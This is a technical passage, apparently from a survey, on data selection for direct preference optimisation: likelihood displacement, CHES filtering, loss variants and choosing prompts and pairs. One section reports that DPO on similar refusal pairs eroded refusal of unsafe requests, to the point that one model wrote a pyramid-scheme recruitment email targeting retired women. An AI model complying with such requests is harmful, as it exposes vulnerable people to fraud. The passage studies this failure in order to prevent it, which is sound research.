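A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The score's formula has the same form as the condition for that fall, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_w\|^2>0$, but uses hidden states instead of gradients. In the last layer, the inner product of two responses' gradients is a weighted sum of inner products between their hidden states. The weights lie between −2 and 2, and on average across the models and datasets tested, more than 69% of them were positive. Razin and colleagues set them all to 1, so a developer can score the data with a single forward pass.

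This simplification removes information about the tokens. Two one-token responses to the same prompt have the same hidden state, so their CHES score is always zero, whether the pair is "No" and "Never" or "No" and "Yes". CHES is therefore informative only for longer responses, not for the one-token experiments that motivated it.

The score also depends strongly on length, because hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another. Suppose every hidden state were the same vector of length 1. A pair with 100 chosen and 300 rejected tokens would score 100 × 300 − 100² = 20,000. Swapping the responses would give 300 × 100 − 300² = −60,000. Ranking by CHES would then favour pairs with long chosen responses. The length-normalised form uses average hidden states instead of sums:

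$$\overline{\text{CHES}}=\frac{\langle H_w,H_l\rangle}{|y_w|\,|y_l|}-\frac{\|H_w\|^2}{|y_w|^2}$$

Both pairs in the example now score zero.

Razin and colleagues first tested the original form on UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took 512 from each of five points across the ranking, and trained a model on each set. The chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring set, but lost more probability as the scores rose. Ranking the pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement, and neither did ranking them by the similarity of the two final hidden states. The edit distance result doesn't contradict the sentiment experiment, since UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and are probably seldom near-copies. The comparison did not include a ranking by length difference, so length may account for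 part of CHES's success.

A pair's effect also depends on the rest of the data. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that one pair can lower the likelihood of another pair's chosen response. The most obvious case is when the first pair has that same response as its rejected one, but it can also happen when the two pairs have no response in common. CHES scores each pair alone, so it can't detect these effects.

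### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests. They took the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench as prompts and removed 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses. Each model wrote two responses to every remaining prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to pick the chosen response. They trained on about 370 of the prompts and kept the rest as a test set.

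Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. One epoch of DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rate fell similarly on the test prompts. One of Llama's training prompts asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama initially declined in both responses, with slightly different wording, but after training it wrote the email.

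The researchers compared three remedies. One added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response. Another replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table includes the average change in the chosen responses' log-likelihood.

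| Training | Refusal rate | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Gemma | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | Fell sharply | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | Did not fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | Did not fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on lowest 5% by CHES | Rose more than with SFT term | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering produced higher refusal rates than the SFT term did, even though the researchers tuned the term's strength for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Yet the chosen responses became much less likely when the model was trained on the filtered data. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. A falling chosen likelihood is therefore a reason to read the model's outputs, but it doesn't prove that training has gone wrong.

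Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high CHES scores, and pairs with one of each tended to have low scores. Training on only the two-refusal pairs or only the two-non-refusal pairs lowered refusal rates about as much as training on everything, which supports the idea that similar responses cause the drop. A developer with a reliable refusal classifier could therefore probably get much of the benefit without computing CHES, by dropping pairs with two responses of the same type.

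The filtered set had only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the data, or about 55 pairs, gave similar results, but refusal rates fell when the researchers kept more. They did not compare these runs with random subsets of the same size, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data. The human-labelled pairs are better evidence that distinct responses help, because that set was not reduced in size, although the learning rate was a fifth of that in the original run. Razin and colleagues also leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless.

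### Changing the loss instead of the data

Filtering out pairs with similar chosen and rejected responses also discards anything the model could have learned from them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may still hold useful information, even if a margin-based loss can't use it safely. Its method searches for small parameter changes that raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Most other remedies keep ordinary gradient training and modify DPO's loss.

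The simplest is the SFT term, which adds $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss. The coefficient on the chosen gradient becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha$, and the coefficient on the rejected gradient does not change. The next table gives the changes per unit of learning rate for pair C at the first step of training, with $\beta=0.1$.

| SFT weight $\alpha$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
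|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 0.06 | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.95 | +1.85 | −0.90 |

A small SFT term fixes the problem, but a large one makes the rejected response more likely too and reverses the preference. This happens because the two gradients are so similar that making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues derive a general trade-off for losses of this kind, in which making it easier for the chosen response to rise in probability makes it harder for the rejected one to fall. They suggest weighting the two gradients inversely to their norms, which guarantees that neither response's probability moves in the wrong direction, at least for a small step on one pair. In pair C, this would give the chosen response about 2.24 times the weight of the rejected one.

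*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also finds the SFT term hard to tune. At the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, this term contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen gradient as DPO does. DPO's share shrinks further as the margin grows, so late in training the model mostly imitates the chosen responses and may overfit to them. In an example with two responses, SFT weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from the reference model.

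DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

$$m-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\,-\beta\rho(y_w)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Take $\beta=0.1$ and a pair whose log-likelihood ratios to the reference are −2 for the chosen response and −7 for the rejected one. DPO's margin is 0.5. With $\lambda=5$, the penalty is 1, which reduces the margin to −0.5. But the model can get back to 0.5 by lowering the rejected ratio to −17, without making the chosen response any more likely. Cho and colleagues object to DPOP for this reason. In practice the penalty can still help, since Yuan and colleagues found that chosen log-likelihoods consistently rose with DPOP on the summarisation data.

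Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. In the DPO loss, it replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Even if the policy's probability for the rejected response drops to zero, the mixture stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most $\beta\log 2$ to the margin, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response.

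This also puts a floor under the chosen response when training on a single pair. If the loss never rises above its starting value, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}\ge\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, a drop of 0.69 in log-likelihood, compared with average drops of 48 and 59 in the refusal experiment. With many pairs, the average training loss can improve while individual pairs get worse, so this limit is no longer guaranteed for each pair. Cho and colleagues report that BDPO outperformed DPO, DPOP and DPO with an SFT term.

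Among other remedies, *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge to weaken the downward push on the rejected response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure that DPO's derivation uses for drift from the reference model. MixDPO uses SFT for pairs with a small gap between their responses.

Keeping the chosen response likely doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026), who was not involved in the gradient-entanglement work, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, using a loss that combined a per-token version of DPO with an SFT term. Over eight runs, the likelihood of the chosen responses stayed almost level, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. By the end, the average probability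 of each rejected token had fallen by a factor of about a million.

Yuan tested the model on three tasks before and after this training. Accuracy fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories, by 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls, and by 0.55 points at extracting details from filings. The last drop was within the study's preset limit for no meaningful change. The preference data contained no examples of the sorting task, and most of its chosen responses were long analyses, whereas the sorting task required only a label. But the data also contained no examples of the extraction task, where accuracy barely changed, so lack of coverage alone doesn't explain the 30-point drop.

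The likelihood of the correct answers was a better warning sign than the likelihood of the chosen responses. It fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for sorting, and the tasks with larger drops also lost more accuracy. Yuan did not run DPO without the SFT term, so we can't tell from the study whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it. A developer who uses an SFT term should still track the likelihood of correct answers on tasks outside the preference data, because it can fall while the likelihood of the chosen responses holds steady.

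## Putting together the chosen and rejected sides

Filtering chosen and rejected responses separately, each by its own score, can break up many preference pairs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs and keeps the better-scoring half of each side. If the two scores are independent, only about 2,500 pairs keep both responses. About 5,000 lose one response, and the remaining 2,500 lose both. To keep half the pairs intact, the developer would have to keep about 71% of each side.

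Scores for two responses to the same prompt are rarely independent. Reward models tend to score both responses highly when the prompt is easy, so a developer who keeps high-reward chosen responses and low-reward rejected ones will probably end up with fewer than 2,500 pairs. Most of those pairs will have large reward gaps, even though the developer did not intend to select by gap.

Responses left without their original partners can still be useful if the dataset has several responses per prompt, as UltraFeedback does. The developer can pair a remaining chosen response with any remaining rejected response to the same prompt, after checking that the chosen one still scores higher.

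Otherwise, the developer can switch to a loss that doesn't need pairs. The best known is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It labels each response as desirable or undesirable and gives it the loss

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho(y)-z)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

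where $\rho(y)$ is the log-likelihood ratio to the reference model and $z$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference overall. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, developers usually make $\lambda_D n_D$ and $\lambda_U n_U$ roughly equal. The filter above leaves 5,000 responses on each side, so equal weights will do. If it had left 5,000 chosen and 1,000 rejected responses, each rejected one would need about five times the weight, which would also multiply the effect of any mislabelled ones. KTO also gives up the comparison within a prompt, where much of what the two responses share cancels out.

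### How much the quality of each side matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* collected five responses to every prompt and ranked them with a reward model. It then trained the SFT model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs from different ranks. Some runs kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, while others kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7% before this training.

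| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback (%) | Open Assistant 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Moving the rejected response across the same number of ranks changed it by 2.9 points. Scores on the maths benchmark GSM8K varied much less, from 78.6% to 80.8% across all UltraFeedback runs.

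A better chosen response also widens the reward gap, so the researchers built more datasets to separate the two effects. When the gaps were nearly equal, better chosen responses added 8.7 points in one comparison and 7.1 in another. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

The paper's theory starts from the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, that policy is

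$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Responses gain probability if they are more common on the chosen side than on the rejected side. Two rejected sets that differ only in responses the chosen side rarely contains can lead to much the same policy, because the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is small for those responses either way. This argument doesn't apply to rejected responses that resemble the chosen ones, where the ratio depends on both sides.

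Another theorem, about coverage, is that a DPO step leaves a high-reward response's probability unchanged if that response never appears in the distribution that supplies the pairs. If the response does appear, its probability rises when it wins more comparisons than the current policy predicts, and falls when it wins fewer. The theorem can't be literally true of a real network, because responses share parameters. In the likelihood displacement experiments, for example, "Yes" gained probability from training on "No" and "Never". But DPO still has no direct signal to promote good answers that are missing from the data, so a developer should check that a filter hasn't removed the best responses to a whole category of prompts.

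The researchers also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about $\beta/2$, so the average gradient of the loss is roughly $-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g_w]-\mathbb{E}[g_l]\big)$. For responses sampled from the policy itself, the average log-likelihood gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all responses must always sum to 1. The rejected term therefore vanishes. Including the next-order term gives

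$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

which is SFT on the chosen responses with a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. The experiments mostly agree. On UltraFeedback, online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% and continued SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Ordinary DPO on the best/worst pairs had reached 36.5% on UltraFeedback, so imitating the best responses was enough for nearly all of the improvement over the starting model.

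The cancellation requires unfiltered samples from the current policy, so it no longer holds if the developer keeps only the bad samples or takes rejected responses from another model. The rejected side also made a clear difference in one of the paper's own experiments. Mixing in 10% of data with rejected responses from the model being trained raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any change in the rejected response's rank had produced. With low-quality chosen responses, the same mix raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

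### Dropping pairs with weak chosen responses

Developers were already filtering on the chosen side in 2024, when Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues proposed fDPO in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. The method first trains a reward model on the preference data. Before each epoch, the policy generates one response to every remaining prompt, and the reward model scores both that response and the chosen one. If the policy's response scores higher, fDPO permanently drops the pair. It uses the generated responses only for this comparison, not for training.

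Morimura and colleagues argue that poor chosen responses hurt training more than good rejected responses do. Raising the probability of a poor response takes probability away from better ones, while lowering the probability of a few good responses leaves many others available. This is plausible, but lowering the probability of one good response may also lower the probability of similar ones.

In experiments with small Pythia models, response quality affected DPO more than it affected reinforcement learning with a reward model, and fDPO improved on DPO when the data had mixed quality. However, the filter is rather random because each check uses only one generated response. A chosen response that beats 80% of the policy's outputs has a 33% chance of passing five checks, even if the policy doesn't improve between them. Comparing the chosen response with the average of several samples would make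 the filter more reliable but would take more compute.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

When a small model learns from a stronger one, developers often use the stronger model's responses as chosen and the small model's own responses as rejected. Cai and colleagues tested whether the rejected responses should come from a different model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on verified programming solutions from GPT-4o, then ran DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and the rejected response always failed at least one test. Within each model size, only the source of the rejected responses changed.

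The table gives the average success rate over four sampled solutions to each of 5,000 held-out problems. The continued-SFT runs used only the chosen responses.

| Model trained | Before DPO (%) | Continued SFT (%) | Rejects from the fine-tuned model itself (%) | Rejects from its original version (%) | Rejects from smaller Qwen models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
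| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

Every smaller source beat continued SFT and both versions of the model's own rejects. The smaller sources also had an estimated generation cost of 0.9% to 50% of the original model's, which was the same size as the model being trained.

The gain seems to be mostly in reliability. For the 72B model, using rejects from smaller models rather than from its original version raised the average success rate by up to 1.7 points, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts by at most 0.7 points. The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. On the MATH-500 benchmark, rejects from three of the four smaller Qwen models gave the 72B model slightly worse results than its own rejects did.

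Cai and colleagues then changed the rejected responses to see what made them useful. For the 14B model, random gibberish of the same length gave 60.9%, no better than continued SFT. Failed programs paired with the wrong problems gave 62.0%, and the same programs with their tokens shuffled gave 61.7%. Keeping the programs with their original problems gave 62.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the rejected text looking like code, regardless of the particular mistake.

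Rejected responses also worked better when they were less likely under the reference model. From eight candidates per problem, the researchers selected rejected responses for either low or high likelihood, matching the two sets on length and the share of tests passed. With a 1.5B source, the low-likelihood set gave 63.1% and the high-likelihood set 61.9%. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, which makes very implausible rejected responses risky, because the useful ones were still recognisable code. Gibberish, the most implausible text tested, hardly helped.

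These results contradict the claim that the rejected side matters little only if that claim also covers where the rejected responses come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mainly varied the reward scores of rejected responses, whereas Cai and colleagues varied their source and kept all of them incorrect. The online DPO result suggests that the source would matter because a model's own responses largely cancel out on average, leaving something close to SFT, while another model's responses don't.

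The two studies disagree on whether a model's own responses work well as rejected responses. Mixing in 10% of them helped in general chat, but using them for every pair hurt most of the code models. A developer should therefore improve the chosen responses first, then try rejected responses from two or three sources, including a small model.

### Choosing two responses from many samples

Developers often build preference pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt from the model they are training, then using the highest-reward response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. This works well with five samples, but when Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number to 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the results usually stopped improving or got worse.

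To find out why, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 200 rewards for each prompt. They took the responses with rewards closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, plus those with the minimum and maximum rewards. These seven positions make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each, for 84 runs in total. The table shows length-controlled win rates when the chosen response had the maximum reward.

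| Rejected response | Llama base (%) | Llama instruct (%) | Mistral base (%) | Mistral instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The best rejected response was at $\mu-2\sigma$ for all four models, although for Llama instruct anything from there up to the mean worked almost as well. Rejected responses close to the chosen one did badly because the model struggled to tell them apart. Using the minimum as the rejected response gave the lowest training loss but worse models, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may often have an obvious flaw, such as repetition, so the model can learn to reject it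 without learning much about quality.

For practical use, they recommend the simpler rule of taking the best of all $n$ samples as chosen and the worst of five random samples as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed rewards it averages about $\mu-1.2\sigma$. The rule works anyway, probably because the good region is fairly wide.

Extra samples bring diminishing returns. The expected reward of the best response is about $1.2\sigma$ above the mean with five samples and $2.7\sigma$ with 200. For Llama instruct, the rule with 400 samples reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the rejected response was the worst of all 400. An earlier study reached 48.2% with five samples, so it is hard to justify sampling 80 times as many responses for less than one percentage point.

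A developer can also choose the two responses together. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the difference the model should learn by the total difference between the responses:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_w-r_l)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $r_w-r_l$ is the external reward gap, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-likelihoods under the reference model. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a log-likelihood difference of 200, while another has a reward gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 300 and a log-likelihood difference of 60. The second pair's DCRM is about 46% higher because a larger share of the difference between its responses is useful.

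Across many training sets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Huang and Goyal then re-paired existing responses by choosing the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt. With five responses from LLaMA-3.2-1B itself, the length-controlled win rate was 24.8%, up from 22.8% with the usual best-and-worst pairs. With LLaMA-2-7B, the win rate hardly changed, at 22.4%.

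Which distance to use is less clear. Dropping the edit distance from the formula for LLaMA-2-7B raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 24.0% but lowered the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. Dropping the reward gap cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 14.8%, since the formula then picks the two most similar responses.

DCRM doesn't account for how good the chosen response is, so a pair of poor responses can score highly. It also favours short responses, because the edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer response. A developer should set a minimum reward for the chosen response before using DCRM, and compare scores only among pairs of responses to the same prompt.

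### How differences between the sides become the lesson

DPO learns any consistent difference between the two sides, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose 60% of chosen responses contain a bulleted list, compared with 30% of rejected ones, and that lists have nothing to do with anything else in the responses. By the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of a list by

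$$\left(\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.3/0.7}\right)^{1/\beta}=3.5^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model uses lists 30% of the time and $\beta=1$, the trained model will use them 60% of the time. At the usual $\beta=0.1$, the odds of using a list rise by a factor of about 276,000, so the model would almost always use them. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it moves toward it. A difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses works the same way.

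Huang and Goyal compared pairs whose responses both came from one model with pairs whose responses came from two. They also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs, and counted how many of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness. They did the same for the model's outputs before and after training. These are the results for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which had a win rate of 14.2% before training.

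| Source of the pairs | Win rate (%) | Useful differences in the data (%) | Useful differences learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B itself | 22.8 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B on both sides | 24.6 | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B on both sides | 19.4 | 37.8 | 35.6 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral, labelled by reward model | 20.0 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma always chosen | 10.3 | 36.3 | 23.3 |

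The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same responses. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs, so always choosing Gemma reversed its label in the other 30%. Always choosing Gemma also meant that a response's source always predicted its label, and the trained model picked up stylistic differences between the sources, such as Gemma's greater use of emojis. The effect was smaller for LLaMA-2-7B, whose win rate was 14.1% with the reward model's labels and 13.3% with Gemma always chosen.

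A developer can remove this clue by balancing the sources. If Gemma supplied the chosen response in 700 of 1,000 pairs and Mistral in the other 300, the developer could keep all 300 pairs where Mistral's response was chosen and a random 300 of the rest. Each model would then supply half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, but 40% of the data would be discarded. Balancing the sources within each topic would also prevent the source from predicting the label within a single topic, such as code.

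Chosen and rejected responses can come from different sources without doing harm. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and another model wrote every rejected one, yet DPO still helped. Their labels came from running the code, and the models had already learned to imitate GPT-4o before DPO, so its style was no longer new to them. Developers should be more cautious with open-ended chat, where no test can confirm the label and judges may reward style.

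### Choosing the prompts

Some prompts can't produce a useful pair because all the model's responses to them are about equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this by sampling $n$ responses to a prompt, usually five, and scoring them with a reward model. For every two responses, they compute the probability $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ that the first is better. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's preference variance:

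$$\text{PVar}(x)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

The mean preference probability is always one half because each pair counts in both directions. A prompt whose five responses have rewards of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has a preference variance of 0.08, while one with rewards of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 has a variance of 0.12. The gap between the best and worst rewards is 3 for both prompts, so it can't distinguish them.

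Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient that is proportional to the cube root of its preference variance, computed with the policy's implicit rewards. This bound fails at the start of training, when the implicit rewards are all zero but the gradient is not. A second theorem uses the external reward model instead, but it adds an error term for the disagreement between that model and the implicit rewards, and this term can be large at the start of training. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

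They compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rates were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%, in that order. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, they were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. Selecting by preference variance also beat selecting by reward gap by 0.4 to 2.1 points on two other datasets.

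In another experiment, they kept UltraFeedback's original labels and trained on only the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. This gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They didn't train on a random 10% for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from using less data.

Prompts can also be too hard for the model. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, call a prompt harder when ten sampled responses to it have a lower average reward. They trained on the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts and on equally large random samples of the rest. Tulu-3-8B-SFT reached 24.2% when trained on the hard prompts and an average of 29.5% when trained on the easier samples. For the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%, so which prompts are too hard depends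 on the model.

Dropping the hardest 30% of prompts raised Tulu's win rate from 34.4% to 36.9%, while dropping a random 30% lowered it to 33.5%. But the gain over the full set was only 0.6 points on Arena-Hard. The researchers tried several percentages on AlpacaEval 2, and the win rate began to fall when they dropped more than 30%, so the best cut-off may be different on another test.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether better chosen responses would improve training on the hard prompts, as they should if chosen quality matters most. Taking the best of 20 samples instead of five for the hardest 20% of prompts gave a win rate of 33.6%, slightly below the 34.4% for the unchanged dataset. Taking chosen responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct made no difference for the hardest 20%, and for the hardest 40% it cut the win rate to 26.1%. They conclude that the limit is the model's ability, not the quality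 of the chosen responses. The second test doesn't establish this, because the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs also came from different models. The trained model's answers became about a quarter longer, so it may have learned the larger model's style.

A low average reward may also reflect a prompt's topic more than its difficulty. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare. Preference variance avoids this problem because it uses only differences within a prompt. A developer can compute both measures from the same samples and start by dropping prompts that are low on both. A hard prompt with high variance has at least one response much better than the others, so it may be worth keeping.

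## Deciding whether to keep easy or difficult pairs

Studies of DPO disagree about whether to train on easy or difficult preference pairs. Part of the disagreement is about what makes a pair difficult. Suppose a developer can keep only one of the two pairs below. A judge rated the responses out of ten, and the margins come from a model that has already trained on similar pairs.

| Pair | Ratings (chosen, rejected) | Implicit reward margin | DPO loss |
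|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8 | +2.0 | 0.13 |
| B | 9, 4 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Filtering for large rating gaps and filtering for low validation loss are both meant to find easy pairs, but the first keeps B and the second keeps A. Validation loss is lower for A because the trained model ranks A's responses correctly and B's incorrectly. A rule that keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit margins is meant to find difficult pairs, and it keeps B too.

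The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so keeping the pairs with the lowest validation losses is the opposite of keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Yet published experiments report gains from both rules. Both require a model that has already had some preference training, because every pair's implicit margin is 0 when training begins.

### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues argue that some pairs are beyond a given model's ability and that training on them makes the model worse. They first measure difficulty by a pair's learned step, the point in training after which the model reliably prefers the chosen response:

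$$\text{LS}=\min\big\{\,s:\; m_t>0.4\ \text{ for every step } t>s\,\big\}$$

Here $m_t$ is the pair's implicit reward margin after $t$ updates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.4 means the policy gives the chosen response about a 60% chance of being preferred. They compute the learned step only for held-out pairs, so a pair can't look easy just because it came up early in training.

One study tracked 300 UltraFeedback pairs across 40 training runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so a pair's difficulty is not just the result of chance in one run.

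Finding a pair's learned step requires evaluating the model after every update, which is too slow for a whole dataset. The selection method, Selective DPO, therefore ranks pairs by their average validation loss, using six models that each trained on half the data and scored the other half. Average learned step and average validation loss had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for all four models tested.

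The main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k, which has cleaner labels. Training on the difficult pairs lowered the win rate for every model on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones. The table shows the final results on UltraFeedback, where Selective DPO kept half the pairs.

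| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO, all pairs | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The gains are large, but the raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one for both models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. For this comparison, they also took the DPO scores from another group's paper instead of running DPO themselves.

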